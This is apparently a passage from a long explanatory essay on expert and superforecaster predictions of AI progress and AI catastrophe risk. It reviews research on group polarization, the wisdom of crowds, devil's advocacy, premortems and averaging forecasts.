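Researchers need to ask the same people more than once to find out whether surprises like these have changed minds. Sarma and colleagues note that AI researchers' median date for AGI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. But they consider it an open question whether researchers were responding to evidence or just continuing an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

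LEAP can follow individuals because its panelists answer a new survey about once a month, explaining their reasoning each time. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts, whom the organizers chose because policymakers would be likely to consult them: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy researchers. The panel also includes superforecasters and a large sample of the public. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament, and the rest through strong results on a public forecasting site. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

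In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the organizers asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040. Panelists used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
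|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved in nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. In 2025, superforecasters most often said AI would probably be a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. By 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", like electricity, as experts already had.

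The averages hide a lot of movement in both directions. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered theirs by that much, and the rest moved by one level or less. LEAP has no comparison group that missed the year's news, so we can't be sure that events caused the change. But the two groups weren't debating each other, and superforecasters, who had further to move, moved about twice as far. We would expect this if both groups were responding to the same surprising evidence.

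Superforecasters now predict slightly earlier dates than experts do. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that the two groups mostly agreed, and that where they disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. In spring 2026, the superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2047, three years before the experts'. Their median year for AI completing software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% reliability, was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

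Both groups still expected slower progress than occurred. They expected the longest tasks that AI could do with that reliability to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Most of the increase that panelists had expected over eight months had therefore happened before some of them finished the survey.

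People who agree about AI progress may still disagree about its danger. In 2023, the skeptics and concerned participants expected AI to have similar capabilities by 2100 but disagreed widely about the risk.

### What LEAP's experts think about catastrophe

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about an AI catastrophe, using much the same definition as the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians without any assumption about AI progress. These appear below alongside the experts' forecasts assuming either slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

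| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Going by these medians, an expert who became certain of rapid progress would raise their estimate for 2100 from 5% to 10%. That is a significant change, but much smaller than the differences between people. Experts also attributed about two-thirds of catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

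Experts also expected the same rapid progress to bring benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Experts expected life expectancy in the United States in 2100 to be 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Someone who comes to expect faster progress can therefore become both more hopeful and more concerned.

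Neither of the institute's summaries of the risk survey gives the superforecasters' medians for an AI catastrophe, which would best show whether the XPT gap has closed. The superforecasters did give higher odds than the experts to a much smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, so they don't dismiss every danger from AI. But the smallest event that counted as such a disaster could be 10 million times less deadly than a catastrophe, and people can easily expect the smaller event without expecting a catastrophe.

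The AI experts who gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 in the XPT are not the same people as the experts behind LEAP's 5%, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The XPT recruited people who worked on AI risk and were willing to argue about it for months, and many of its experts had ties to effective altruism. LEAP recruited prominent people in several professions, including economists, whether or not they had thought much about catastrophe. XPT participants also gave their final answers after long discussion, while LEAP panelists answer alone in under an hour. Even the superforecasters, who qualified in similar ways for both projects, may be largely different people. Only a repeat of the XPT question with the original participants would show how their views have changed.

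### What a mixed group would have predicted

On the AI questions that have resolved, experts and superforecasters mostly erred in the same direction, so combining their forecasts could not have removed the error. Averaging the two groups' probabilities for each of the four XPT results gives a Brier score of 0.69, which is better than the superforecasters' 0.82 but worse than the experts' 0.58. Any mixture of their forecasts would also have underestimated how long AI's tasks would be by the end of 2026.

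The median forecast of all XPT participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's because taking the median removed mistakes that people made separately, such as misreading a question or guessing wildly. It couldn't correct for nearly everyone's belief that AI would improve more slowly than it did.

Adding superforecasters to a group of experts may not add much variety. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement among individual experts accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each person's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. But computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers differed little as groups, and most differences between experts and superforecasters were also small, so a panel with every profession on it can still lean one way. LEAP doesn't report its members' temperaments either, so nobody knows whether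 a panel with a balance of temperaments can also lean one way.

A better mixture of forecasts for AI progress would have included more that overestimated it, such as those from the heads of AI companies or *AI 2027*. But the boldest forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were the furthest from the truth, and in 2022 it wasn't obvious which of these technologies would exceed expectations and which would fall short.

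## Do like-minded groups become more extreme or more accurate?

Optimists who discuss AI only with other optimists, and pessimists who discuss it only with other pessimists, might drift further from the truth, which would be a reason to mix them. Researchers have found that people who discuss politics with others on their own side usually come away with stronger opinions. But like-minded people who make numerical estimates and see each other's answers tend to become more accurate. The result seems to depend on the kind of question and on how people exchange views.

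### How discussion strengthens opinions

In a 1969 experiment, the psychologists Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked French secondary school students for their opinions of President Charles de Gaulle and of Americans. On average, the students started out liking de Gaulle and disliking Americans. After discussing both in small groups, they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less. Psychologists call this group polarization. A group that already leans one way tends to lean further that way after discussion. David Myers and Helmut Lamm reviewed the early research in 1976 and found the same pattern on many kinds of questions, including jury decisions and choices about risk.

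*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) describes a later experiment with 63 people from two cities in Colorado. Groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and groups from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met separately to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within each group became more alike, while the gap between the cities grew. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that people's anonymous statements of opinion also became more extreme, so they weren't just conforming in public.

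But a more extreme group isn't necessarily less accurate. Whether to allow civil unions isn't a factual question, and a group that becomes more worried about global warming may be moving toward the evidence. The Colorado experiment shows that discussion moved people in the direction they already leaned, but not whether it made them less accurate.

*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) discusses the two main explanations for group polarization. One is that a like-minded group has a one-sided pool of arguments. Suppose five people worried about AI each know two arguments for danger that the others haven't heard, and all five know the same argument for safety. After they share what they know, each knows ten arguments for danger and still only one for safety. It's reasonable to respond to new arguments, but these people will go wrong if they treat the ones they heard as a fair sample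 of those that exist.

The other explanation is comparison with peers. People like to hold the views their group approves of at least as strongly as the other members do. When they discover that others hold those views more strongly than they had assumed, they strengthen their own. This could happen even if nobody gave arguments. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for both explanations, with a larger effect for arguments.

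If one-sided arguments cause much of the problem, organizers can address it without changing the group's members. Sunstein (2000) notes that groups in the political scientist James Fishkin's experiments don't systematically polarize, and attributes this to the setting, in which participants receive materials with competing claims about each issue. A group of pessimists given a good summary of the case for safety might therefore shift less than one left to its own arguments.

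### Partisans who became more accurate

In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola tested like-minded groups on questions that have right answers but tend to divide Americans by party, such as how much unemployment changed while Barack Obama was president. They recruited 2,240 people for the online experiments. Participants in all-Republican or all-Democratic groups answered alone, saw other members' answers and could then revise their own. Individual beliefs became 35% more accurate, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. Republicans' and Democrats' answers also moved closer together, even though neither party saw the other's.

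People who share a bias can correct it by listening to each other. Suppose the true answer is 10, and Dana, Eli and Fay, who belong to the same party, say 12, 18 and 30. All three are too high, and their average is 20. Each then sees the average and moves part of the way toward it.

| | Dana | Eli | Fay | Group average | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 12 | 18 | 30 | 20 | 156 |
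| Dana moves 10% of the way, Eli 50%, Fay 60% | 12.8 | 19 | 24 | 18.6 | 95 |
| Everyone moves 50% | 16 | 19 | 25 | 20 | 114 |
| Dana moves 60%, Eli 50%, Fay 10% | 16.8 | 19 | 29 | 21.6 | 163 |

In the second row, the average moves toward the truth because Fay, who was furthest from it, revised the most. If a group from the other party had started too low, the same process would have raised its average and brought the two parties closer. In the last row, Fay is stubborn and Dana gives way, so the average moves further from the truth. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) proves a general version of this result. When influence is spread democratically, discussion improves the group's estimate if the more accurate members are harder to sway and worsens it if they are easier to sway.

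People do behave a little like those in the second row. Mahjabin and Baten (2025), in *The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks*, used data from the second partisan experiment to compare how far off people's first answers were with how much weight they gave those answers when revising. The correlations on the four questions ranged from −0.12 to −0.19, so people who were further from the truth gave their own answers slightly less weight, presumably because some of them knew they were guessing.

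### Better individuals, but not always a better average

In the third row, everyone moves by the same percentage and the group average doesn't change, yet the members become more accurate on average. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, explain why. For any set of estimates, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of the group average plus the variance, which measures how spread out the estimates are. So whenever people revise,

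$$\Delta(\text{individual error}) = \Delta(\text{group error}) + \Delta(\text{variance}).$$

In the third row, individual error falls by 42, entirely because the spread is smaller. In the second row, it falls by about 61, with 26 from a more accurate group average and 35 from a smaller spread.

Pilgrim and Becker reanalyzed 2,236 trials from six experiments, including the one on partisans. In each trial, a group answered a question. The spread of answers shrank in 90% of the trials. In most conditions, people who changed their answers were more likely to improve than get worse, even when their group's average got worse. This was true whether groups held open discussions or exchanged numbers. The main exception was groups in which a few people had far more influence than the rest. When those groups' averages got worse, individuals improved no more often than chance. The most accurate people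 also tended to benefit, but Pilgrim and Becker divided people into only four levels of accuracy, which they warn may hide how real experts fare.

This distinction matters for a panel on AI risk because readers usually see the panel's combined estimate. A discussion could make the typical panelist more accurate without improving that estimate. The 35% improvement among partisans was also in individual beliefs, so some of it probably came from people becoming more alike.

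A smaller spread also has drawbacks. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues had 144 people answer factual questions and revise their answers after learning what others had said. The answers became more alike, but the groups' collective error did not fall. The answers also shifted so that the truth lay nearer the edge of their range or outside it, which would have misled an outsider who used the range as a guide. Even so, participants became more confident.

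Such false agreement could be especially misleading about AI. If panelists' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from 1% to 40%, readers can tell that nobody knows the answer. If those estimates narrow to between 8% and 12% after a day of discussion, readers may think the panelists have learned something. Unless the panelists shared real evidence, the original range better reflected what they knew.

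Open debate can do better than this. In a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions alone, then debated some of them in groups of five. Averaging the answers agreed on by just four groups gave a more accurate estimate than averaging everyone's initial answers. But these groups weren't like-minded, and people could often explain how they had reached an answer, which helps others spot a good one. It's much harder to tell which explanation is best when the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

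### When one person dominates

*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports that exchanging estimates can improve a group's average when everyone has the same number of connections. When a few people are much more influential, whether the average improves depends on how accurate those people are.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) combined a mathematical model with data from four experiments on 2,885 people. They found that equal influence worked better when the first estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle, but unequal influence worked better when most estimates were low and a few were extremely high, which is common when people guess quantities.

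For example, suppose the truth is 100, nine people say 100 and one says 1,100. The average is 200. If one randomly chosen member's estimate gets a third of the weight and the average gets the rest, the group's answer is about 167 nine times out of ten, which is closer to the truth. But one time in ten the chosen member is the one who said 1,100, and the answer is 500. Success in the model is how often the group gets closer to the truth, so a dominant voice scores better here, even though it doubles the average squared error. Anyone worried about a rare but disastrous misjudgment might still prefer equal voices.

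### Which differences explain the results?

The Colorado and partisan experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible.

| | Colorado groups | Partisan crowds | A panel on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people give | Opinions on policy | Numerical estimates | Probabilities |
| How they interact | Open discussion | They see each other's answers | Either or both |
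| Reason to be accurate | No right answer on most of it | Accuracy was the goal | No outcome for decades |
| Influence | Talkative members can dominate | Spread evenly | Famous members can dominate |

Asking people for numbers and rewarding accuracy seems to make their answers less extreme. In *Do you really believe that?*, about 15% of Republicans strongly rejected the statement that temperatures had risen over the past century, and about 30% of Democrats strongly rejected any link between an area's racial makeup and its crime rate. No such clusters of extreme answers appeared when participants instead estimated the figures and were paid for accuracy. Some answers that look like extreme beliefs may therefore be expressions of loyalty or disapproval.

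How people express their answers also affects how much they learn from each other. *Probabilistic social learning improves the public's judgments of news veracity* reports an experiment in which people judged whether news stories were true and then saw their peers' judgments. People of every political orientation were more likely to improve when they exchanged probabilities than when they exchanged yes-or-no answers. Their odds of improving were nearly eight times as high after adjustment for education, strength of partisanship and other differences. A probability shows how sure someone is, so a person who is 55% sure can have less influence than one who is 95% sure.

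But wanting to be accurate doesn't always prevent polarization. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated people who cared only about being right and found that these people still polarized. One cause was that they judged a source's reliability in a common way, trusting it more when it agreed with what they already believed. The problem got worse in larger networks.

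*Collective wisdom in polarized groups* (Bak-Coleman, Tokita and colleagues, 2022) presents a model based on experiments with people across the political spectrum. In this model, whether opposing groups become more accurate depends on how each side expresses and responds to knowledge and on who talks to whom. Someone who knows these details can predict the result, but the details vary with the question, so the partisan result may not carry over to AI.

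### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

Studies of like-minded groups don't show whether people do better when they work with opponents. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied this question in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, using about 224,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They inferred each editor's politics from how much that editor had contributed to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They call a team "polarized" if it has editors from both ends of the spectrum, which is almost the opposite of a like-minded group that has polarized.

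These mixed teams tended to produce better articles, according to software that rates articles by their content. The link was strongest for political articles, but also appeared for the other two subjects. Editors on the most mixed third of teams discussed a narrower range of topics than those on the least mixed third, and used more varied language. Mixed teams also argued more, but had fewer abusive exchanges and cited Wikipedia's rules more often.

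On political articles, a one-unit increase in the variance of editors' political scores multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 19. Scores run from −1 to +1, so one unit is the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and one with half its members at each extreme. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. If the effect is the same at every level, an increase of 0.04 raises the odds by about 12% ($19^{0.04} \approx 1.12$).

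Editors also chose which articles to work on, so people willing to cooperate with opponents may have been better editors to begin with. Writing an article differs from estimating a probability because an editor from the other side can add a missing fact or find a source for a disputed one, and readers can check both. The XPT's mixed teams had no comparable way to settle their main dispute. The Wikipedia results are better evidence that a mixed panel would write a good summary of the arguments about AI than that it would estimate the risk accurately.

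### What might happen to a group of pessimists

None of these experiments sorted people by optimism. Mahjabin and Baten came closest to varying a personal trait, intellectual humility, which includes awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. In their simulations, humbler groups made smaller errors and the political parties ended up closer together. But the researchers had programmed the humbler agents to be better at recognizing good evidence and less swayed by party, so the result depends heavily on those assumptions. Any conclusion about optimists and pessimists is therefore an inference from experiments on other people and other questions.

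Suppose a group of pessimists overestimates AI risk and its members anonymously exchange probabilities. The partisan experiments suggest that their estimates would become more alike. The group average would improve if the members with the largest errors revised the most, but this tendency was weak even on factual questions, where people have some sense of when they are guessing. Nobody has had feedback on forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the tendency could easily be absent there. In that case, the members would agree more but their average would be as wrong as before, as in the third row of the table.

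It could also look like the last row. Someone who has spent years warning about AI may be the most worried member and the hardest to persuade. Tetlock's hedgehogs, who barely lost confidence when they were wrong, would be especially likely to pull a group toward their view. The same could happen among optimists if the most dismissive member were the most stubborn. A stubborn member might also be right, and on this subject the others would have little way of knowing.

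Open discussion can also expose members to one-sided arguments. If pessimists habitually think of ways AI could go wrong, they would mostly tell each other about new possible disasters, and optimists would mostly tell each other about new safeguards and benefits. Each group could come to trust its own members more because they agree, as Hahn and colleagues' simulated people did. As in Tetlock's research, imagining these scenarios could also make them seem more likely, even if nobody learned anything about AI.

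These shifts could spoil a combined estimate even if both groups moved by the same factor. Suppose optimists start with an average of 2% and pessimists with 10%, for an overall average of 6%. If separate discussions halve the optimists' estimate and double the pessimists', the overall average rises to 10.5%, because the pessimists move up by ten percentage points and the optimists move down by only one.

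The XPT can't show whether like-minded groups become more extreme or more accurate, because its participants worked first in teams of their own type and then in mixed teams, and the changes from start to finish combine the effects of both. The organizers did collect private forecasts before any discussion. This is a sensible precaution for any panel, because it records the original range of opinion and lets readers see how much of the final agreement came from talking.

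## Does assigning someone to argue the other side improve estimates?

A panel with no pessimists could ask one of its optimists to argue the pessimists' case. Organizations do something similar when they set up a red team, a group whose job is to attack a plan or judgment. In AI companies, "red teaming" usually means testing a system for flaws. If an appointed opponent worked as well as a real one, nobody would need to recruit a mixed panel. Experiments suggest that appointed critics help groups make better plans, but there is much less evidence that they make probability estimates more accurate.

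### Appointed critics and better plans

Researchers have mostly studied two methods. In devil's advocacy, someone criticizes a proposal without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, two subgroups argue for rival plans that rest on opposite assumptions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared both with ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Groups using either method made better recommendations and relied on sounder assumptions than the consensus groups, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) reports that groups using the adversarial methods did significantly better than their own members' average, while consensus groups did not.

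It's unclear whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions in the 1986 study, but *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, found the reverse in 25 groups working on a planning task. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who weren't.

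An appointed critic may help partly by getting members to share what they already know. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which each team member held different pieces of the information needed to find the best option. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but also had more personal friction.

These studies mostly measured the quality of decisions. A judge can read a business plan and see whether it addresses its weaknesses, but can't tell from a well-argued forecast of 5% whether the right figure was 1% or 20%. Much of the early research used a task closer to forecasting, in which people learn from experience how several cues predict an outcome. Schweiger and Finger (1984) call the results from that task and others equivocal.

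### Sincere dissent and role-played dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favored a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another person argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter made the same arguments, which the researchers had written in advance. When participants listed their thoughts afterward, those who had faced a devil's advocate had mainly thought of ways to support their original view, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter had considered more sides of the question.

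In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent worked better than all three, including the one in which the group knew the advocate believed the case. This suggests that a panel with a real pessimist shouldn't make that person its official pessimist, because the others may start to treat sincere objections as part of the job.

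Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that someone who truly disagrees stimulates other people's thinking, and that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. That is plausible, but neither experiment tested whether the extra thinking made estimates more accurate, and more thoughts about AI risk could include more bad ones.

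### Premortems

In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized, a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why. Everyone criticizes the plan, so nobody faces the awkwardness of being the only critic. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic and found that a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than listing pros and cons did.

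Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. A premortem on AI would ask people to imagine a catastrophe and work out how it happened, and in Tetlock's research, imagining a scenario made it seem more likely. The exercise could correct a group of optimists who underestimate the risk, but it would make a group that overestimates the risk less accurate.

### Trials with intelligence analysts

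Intelligence agencies have tried to build this kind of challenge into routine work. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq exposed serious failures, a US law required them to use structured analytic techniques. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2, then adds up only the negative ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it as the most likely.

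Ignoring the positive ratings can give strange results. If four pieces of evidence strongly support a hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it, the hypothesis scores −2. A rival with almost no support and one weak piece of evidence against it scores −1, so it ranks higher.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested ACH in a randomized trial with 50 British analysts. Half had just been trained in ACH and had to use it, while the others could use any method. Everyone estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. The researchers calculated the correct answers as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, using Bayes' theorem and assuming the characteristics were independent.

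The ACH group's probabilities were less accurate, off by an average of 26 percentage points compared with 21 in the other group. The difference was medium-sized (0.43 standard deviations) but not statistically significant. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. ACH did help analysts recognize which evidence was useful, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. Their ratings of the evidence had a correlation of 0.68 with its actual value, compared with 0.17 in the other group.

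Neither group did well. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an average error of only 13.5 points, and repeating the tribes' shares of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) would have produced one of 9.5. Statistical correction helped far more than ACH. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to add up to 100% and then averaged across analysts, the error fell by 61%, to about 9 points.

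The two groups worked more similarly than the comparison suggests, though. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined how the same analysts had worked and found that about 80% of the group without ACH drew up a similar table anyway, while most of the ACH group ignored the instruction to count only the evidence against each hypothesis. The trial is therefore better evidence of the effect of teaching analysts ACH than of what would happen if they followed it exactly.

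Later research has also found little support for ACH. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer evidence, such as reports from informants of varying reliability. Those who used ACH did no better on several tests of whether their probabilities were consistent with each other and with their own reading of the evidence. The paper also describes an experiment in which people judged probabilities before and after using ACH, and the group's combined judgments were less accurate afterward.

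### Arguing with yourself

A forecaster can also argue both sides alone. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events. Some then had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and give another, a method Herzog and Hertwig call dialectical bootstrapping. The others simply answered again. The table shows how much averaging the first answer with a second one typically reduced the error, and how often the two answers fell on opposite sides of the truth (bracketing).

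| Source of the second answer | Fall in error | Bracketing |
|---|---|---|
| Same student, answering again | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same student, assuming the first answer was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student | 7.1% | 17.6% |

On these figures, arguing with yourself helps a bit more than half as much as asking someone else. But White and Antonakis showed in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* that its advantage over simply answering again depends on how Herzog and Hertwig measured improvement. They took each student's median improvement over the 40 questions. Students who simply answered again gave the same date 20% of the time, and each repeat counted as zero improvement. Because zero lies between the gains and the losses, it was often the median, as it was for 29 of these 51 students. When White and Antonakis instead compared students' typical errors before and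 after averaging, those who argued with themselves and those who simply answered again had both improved by 5.1 years.

In their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping* (2013), Herzog and Hertwig defended their measure, arguing that people's reluctance to change their answers is a real obstacle that the method overcomes, but they accepted that the method's advantage depends on the measure. Its advantage also depended on the analysis in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024), in which 285 people estimated animals' lifespans, brain weights and other properties. Dialectical bootstrapping beat answering again only when the average excluded the most extreme participants. Participants also gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the truth. Only about a third of the ranges contained it, and arguing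 against the first answer didn't help.

In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) asked people to make an estimate, then answer again as a friend they often disagree with would. Over five experiments with 6,425 people, averaging the two answers seemed to be more accurate than averaging two ordinary guesses. Fiechter reanalyzed the data in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* (2024) and concluded that this benefit was an illusion, because the original analysis hadn't allowed the effect to vary from question to question.

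*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* (2025) reports three larger follow-up experiments by the original researchers. Using the imagined friend raised bracketing from about 20% of answers to between 35% and 42%, but only one of the experiments found an overall gain in accuracy. The method helped on hard questions, where first answers were far from the truth, and tended to hurt on easy ones. In the first experiment, it beat an ordinary second guess on 20 of the 30 hardest questions but only 11 of the 30 easiest.

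Herzog and Hertwig's arithmetic explains why. When two answers fall on opposite sides of the truth, their average is closer to it than the first answer only if the second is less than three times as far off. If the first answer is off by 2, the second must be off by less than 6, so a bold second answer can easily make the estimate worse. If the first is off by 30, the second can be off by almost 90 and still help.

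### Why a second person usually helps more

People can't easily get rid of their own biases by guessing again. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analyzed 1.2 million guesses from contests at Dutch casinos, where visitors estimated the number of objects in a giant champagne glass. Averaging ten guesses from one person was less accurate than averaging one guess each from two people. Even averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person would have been only slightly more accurate than averaging the two people's guesses.

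The reason is that each player's guesses tended to be wrong in the same direction. Averaging them reduces random variation, but not the player's own tendency to guess high or low, which varied about twice as much between players as guesses varied at random. Waiting between guesses helped a little. Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when people made them at the same time, and by about 30% when they made them more than five weeks apart. If an optimistic temperament biases someone's estimates of AI risk, that bias probably persists from one guess to the next. Nobody asked the casino players to argue against themselves, though, so deliberately doing that might work better.

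Gomilsek and colleagues included a deliberate attempt among their methods. Across all the methods, averaging with another participant's answer still gave the better result 8 percentage points more often than averaging with one's own second answer.

In these comparisons, the researchers averaged the estimates, but people left to combine estimates themselves may make poor use of a second opinion. In *Two to Tango*, Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) found that people gave too little weight to a partner's estimate, especially when it was very different from their own. Their estimates became more accurate when they had to discuss the question and agree on a joint answer. De Dreu and Weingart cite evidence that teams decide better when their members start out with genuinely different preferences, but that this benefit quickly disappears when conflict becomes intense.

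### Would a real pessimist add more?

Assigning someone to argue the other side probably improves estimates, although no experiment has compared a real pessimist with an optimist playing one. Sincere dissent stimulates more thought than role-played dissent, and another person's answer usually improves an average more than a second answer of one's own. A real pessimist may also make points that an optimist wouldn't think of, just as the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration left out the concerned group's first argument.

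It is less clear that a pessimist, real or imagined, would improve a probability for a rare event. Van de Calseyde and Efendić warn in an earlier summary of their research, *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds* (2020), that imagining an opponent works much less well when the true answer is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose an optimist gives a 0.5% chance of an AI catastrophe and then, arguing as a pessimist, says 20%. The average is 10.25%. If the right figure is 10%, the exercise has removed almost all the error. If it is 1%, the error has grown from 0.5 to 9.25 percentage points, and only a second answer between 0.5% and 2.5% would have reduced it. A real pessimist who said 20% would have the same effect on the average.

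Van de Calseyde and Efendić also found that the method helped more on questions where people's first answers varied widely, as they do for AI risk. That is a reason to use it for AI risk, but a low true risk would be a reason not to, and nobody knows the true risk. Their questions, such as what share of the world's tea China produces, also had known answers, and people can draw on bits of relevant knowledge when they guess a second time. Someone guessing again about an unprecedented event decades away may only be able to imagine another scenario.

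A panel that can't find a sincere pessimist can still use a devil's advocate to look for arguments it has missed. Members can then decide whether those arguments change their estimates. The number the advocate gives while playing the part shouldn't go into the average, because it isn't anyone's actual estimate.

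## When do opposite biases cancel in an average?

The average of two different forecasts always has a smaller squared error than the mean of their separate squared errors, even when both are wrong in the same direction. An improvement by this measure therefore doesn't prove that opposite biases have canceled.

For example, an optimist and a pessimist might forecast a long series of possible disasters. If the optimist always says 10% and the pessimist always says 50%, their average is always 30%. How good that average is depends on how often the disasters happen.

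### Why averaging beats the typical forecaster

Let $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ be the probabilities that $N$ people give to one event, $\bar{p}$ their average, and $y$ the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Each person's error is the error of the average plus that person's distance from the average:

$$p_i - y = (\bar{p} - y) + (p_i - \bar{p}).$$

Now square both sides and average over the $N$ people. The cross term is $2(\bar{p}-y)$ times the average of $p_i - \bar{p}$, which is zero because the distances above and below the average cancel. Rearranging the rest gives

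$$(\bar{p}-y)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar{p})^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus the spread of their estimates. This is a rearrangement of the identity that Pilgrim and Becker used. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) derives this result and attributes it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994). *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) cites an extension to other scoring rules, including the logarithmic score.

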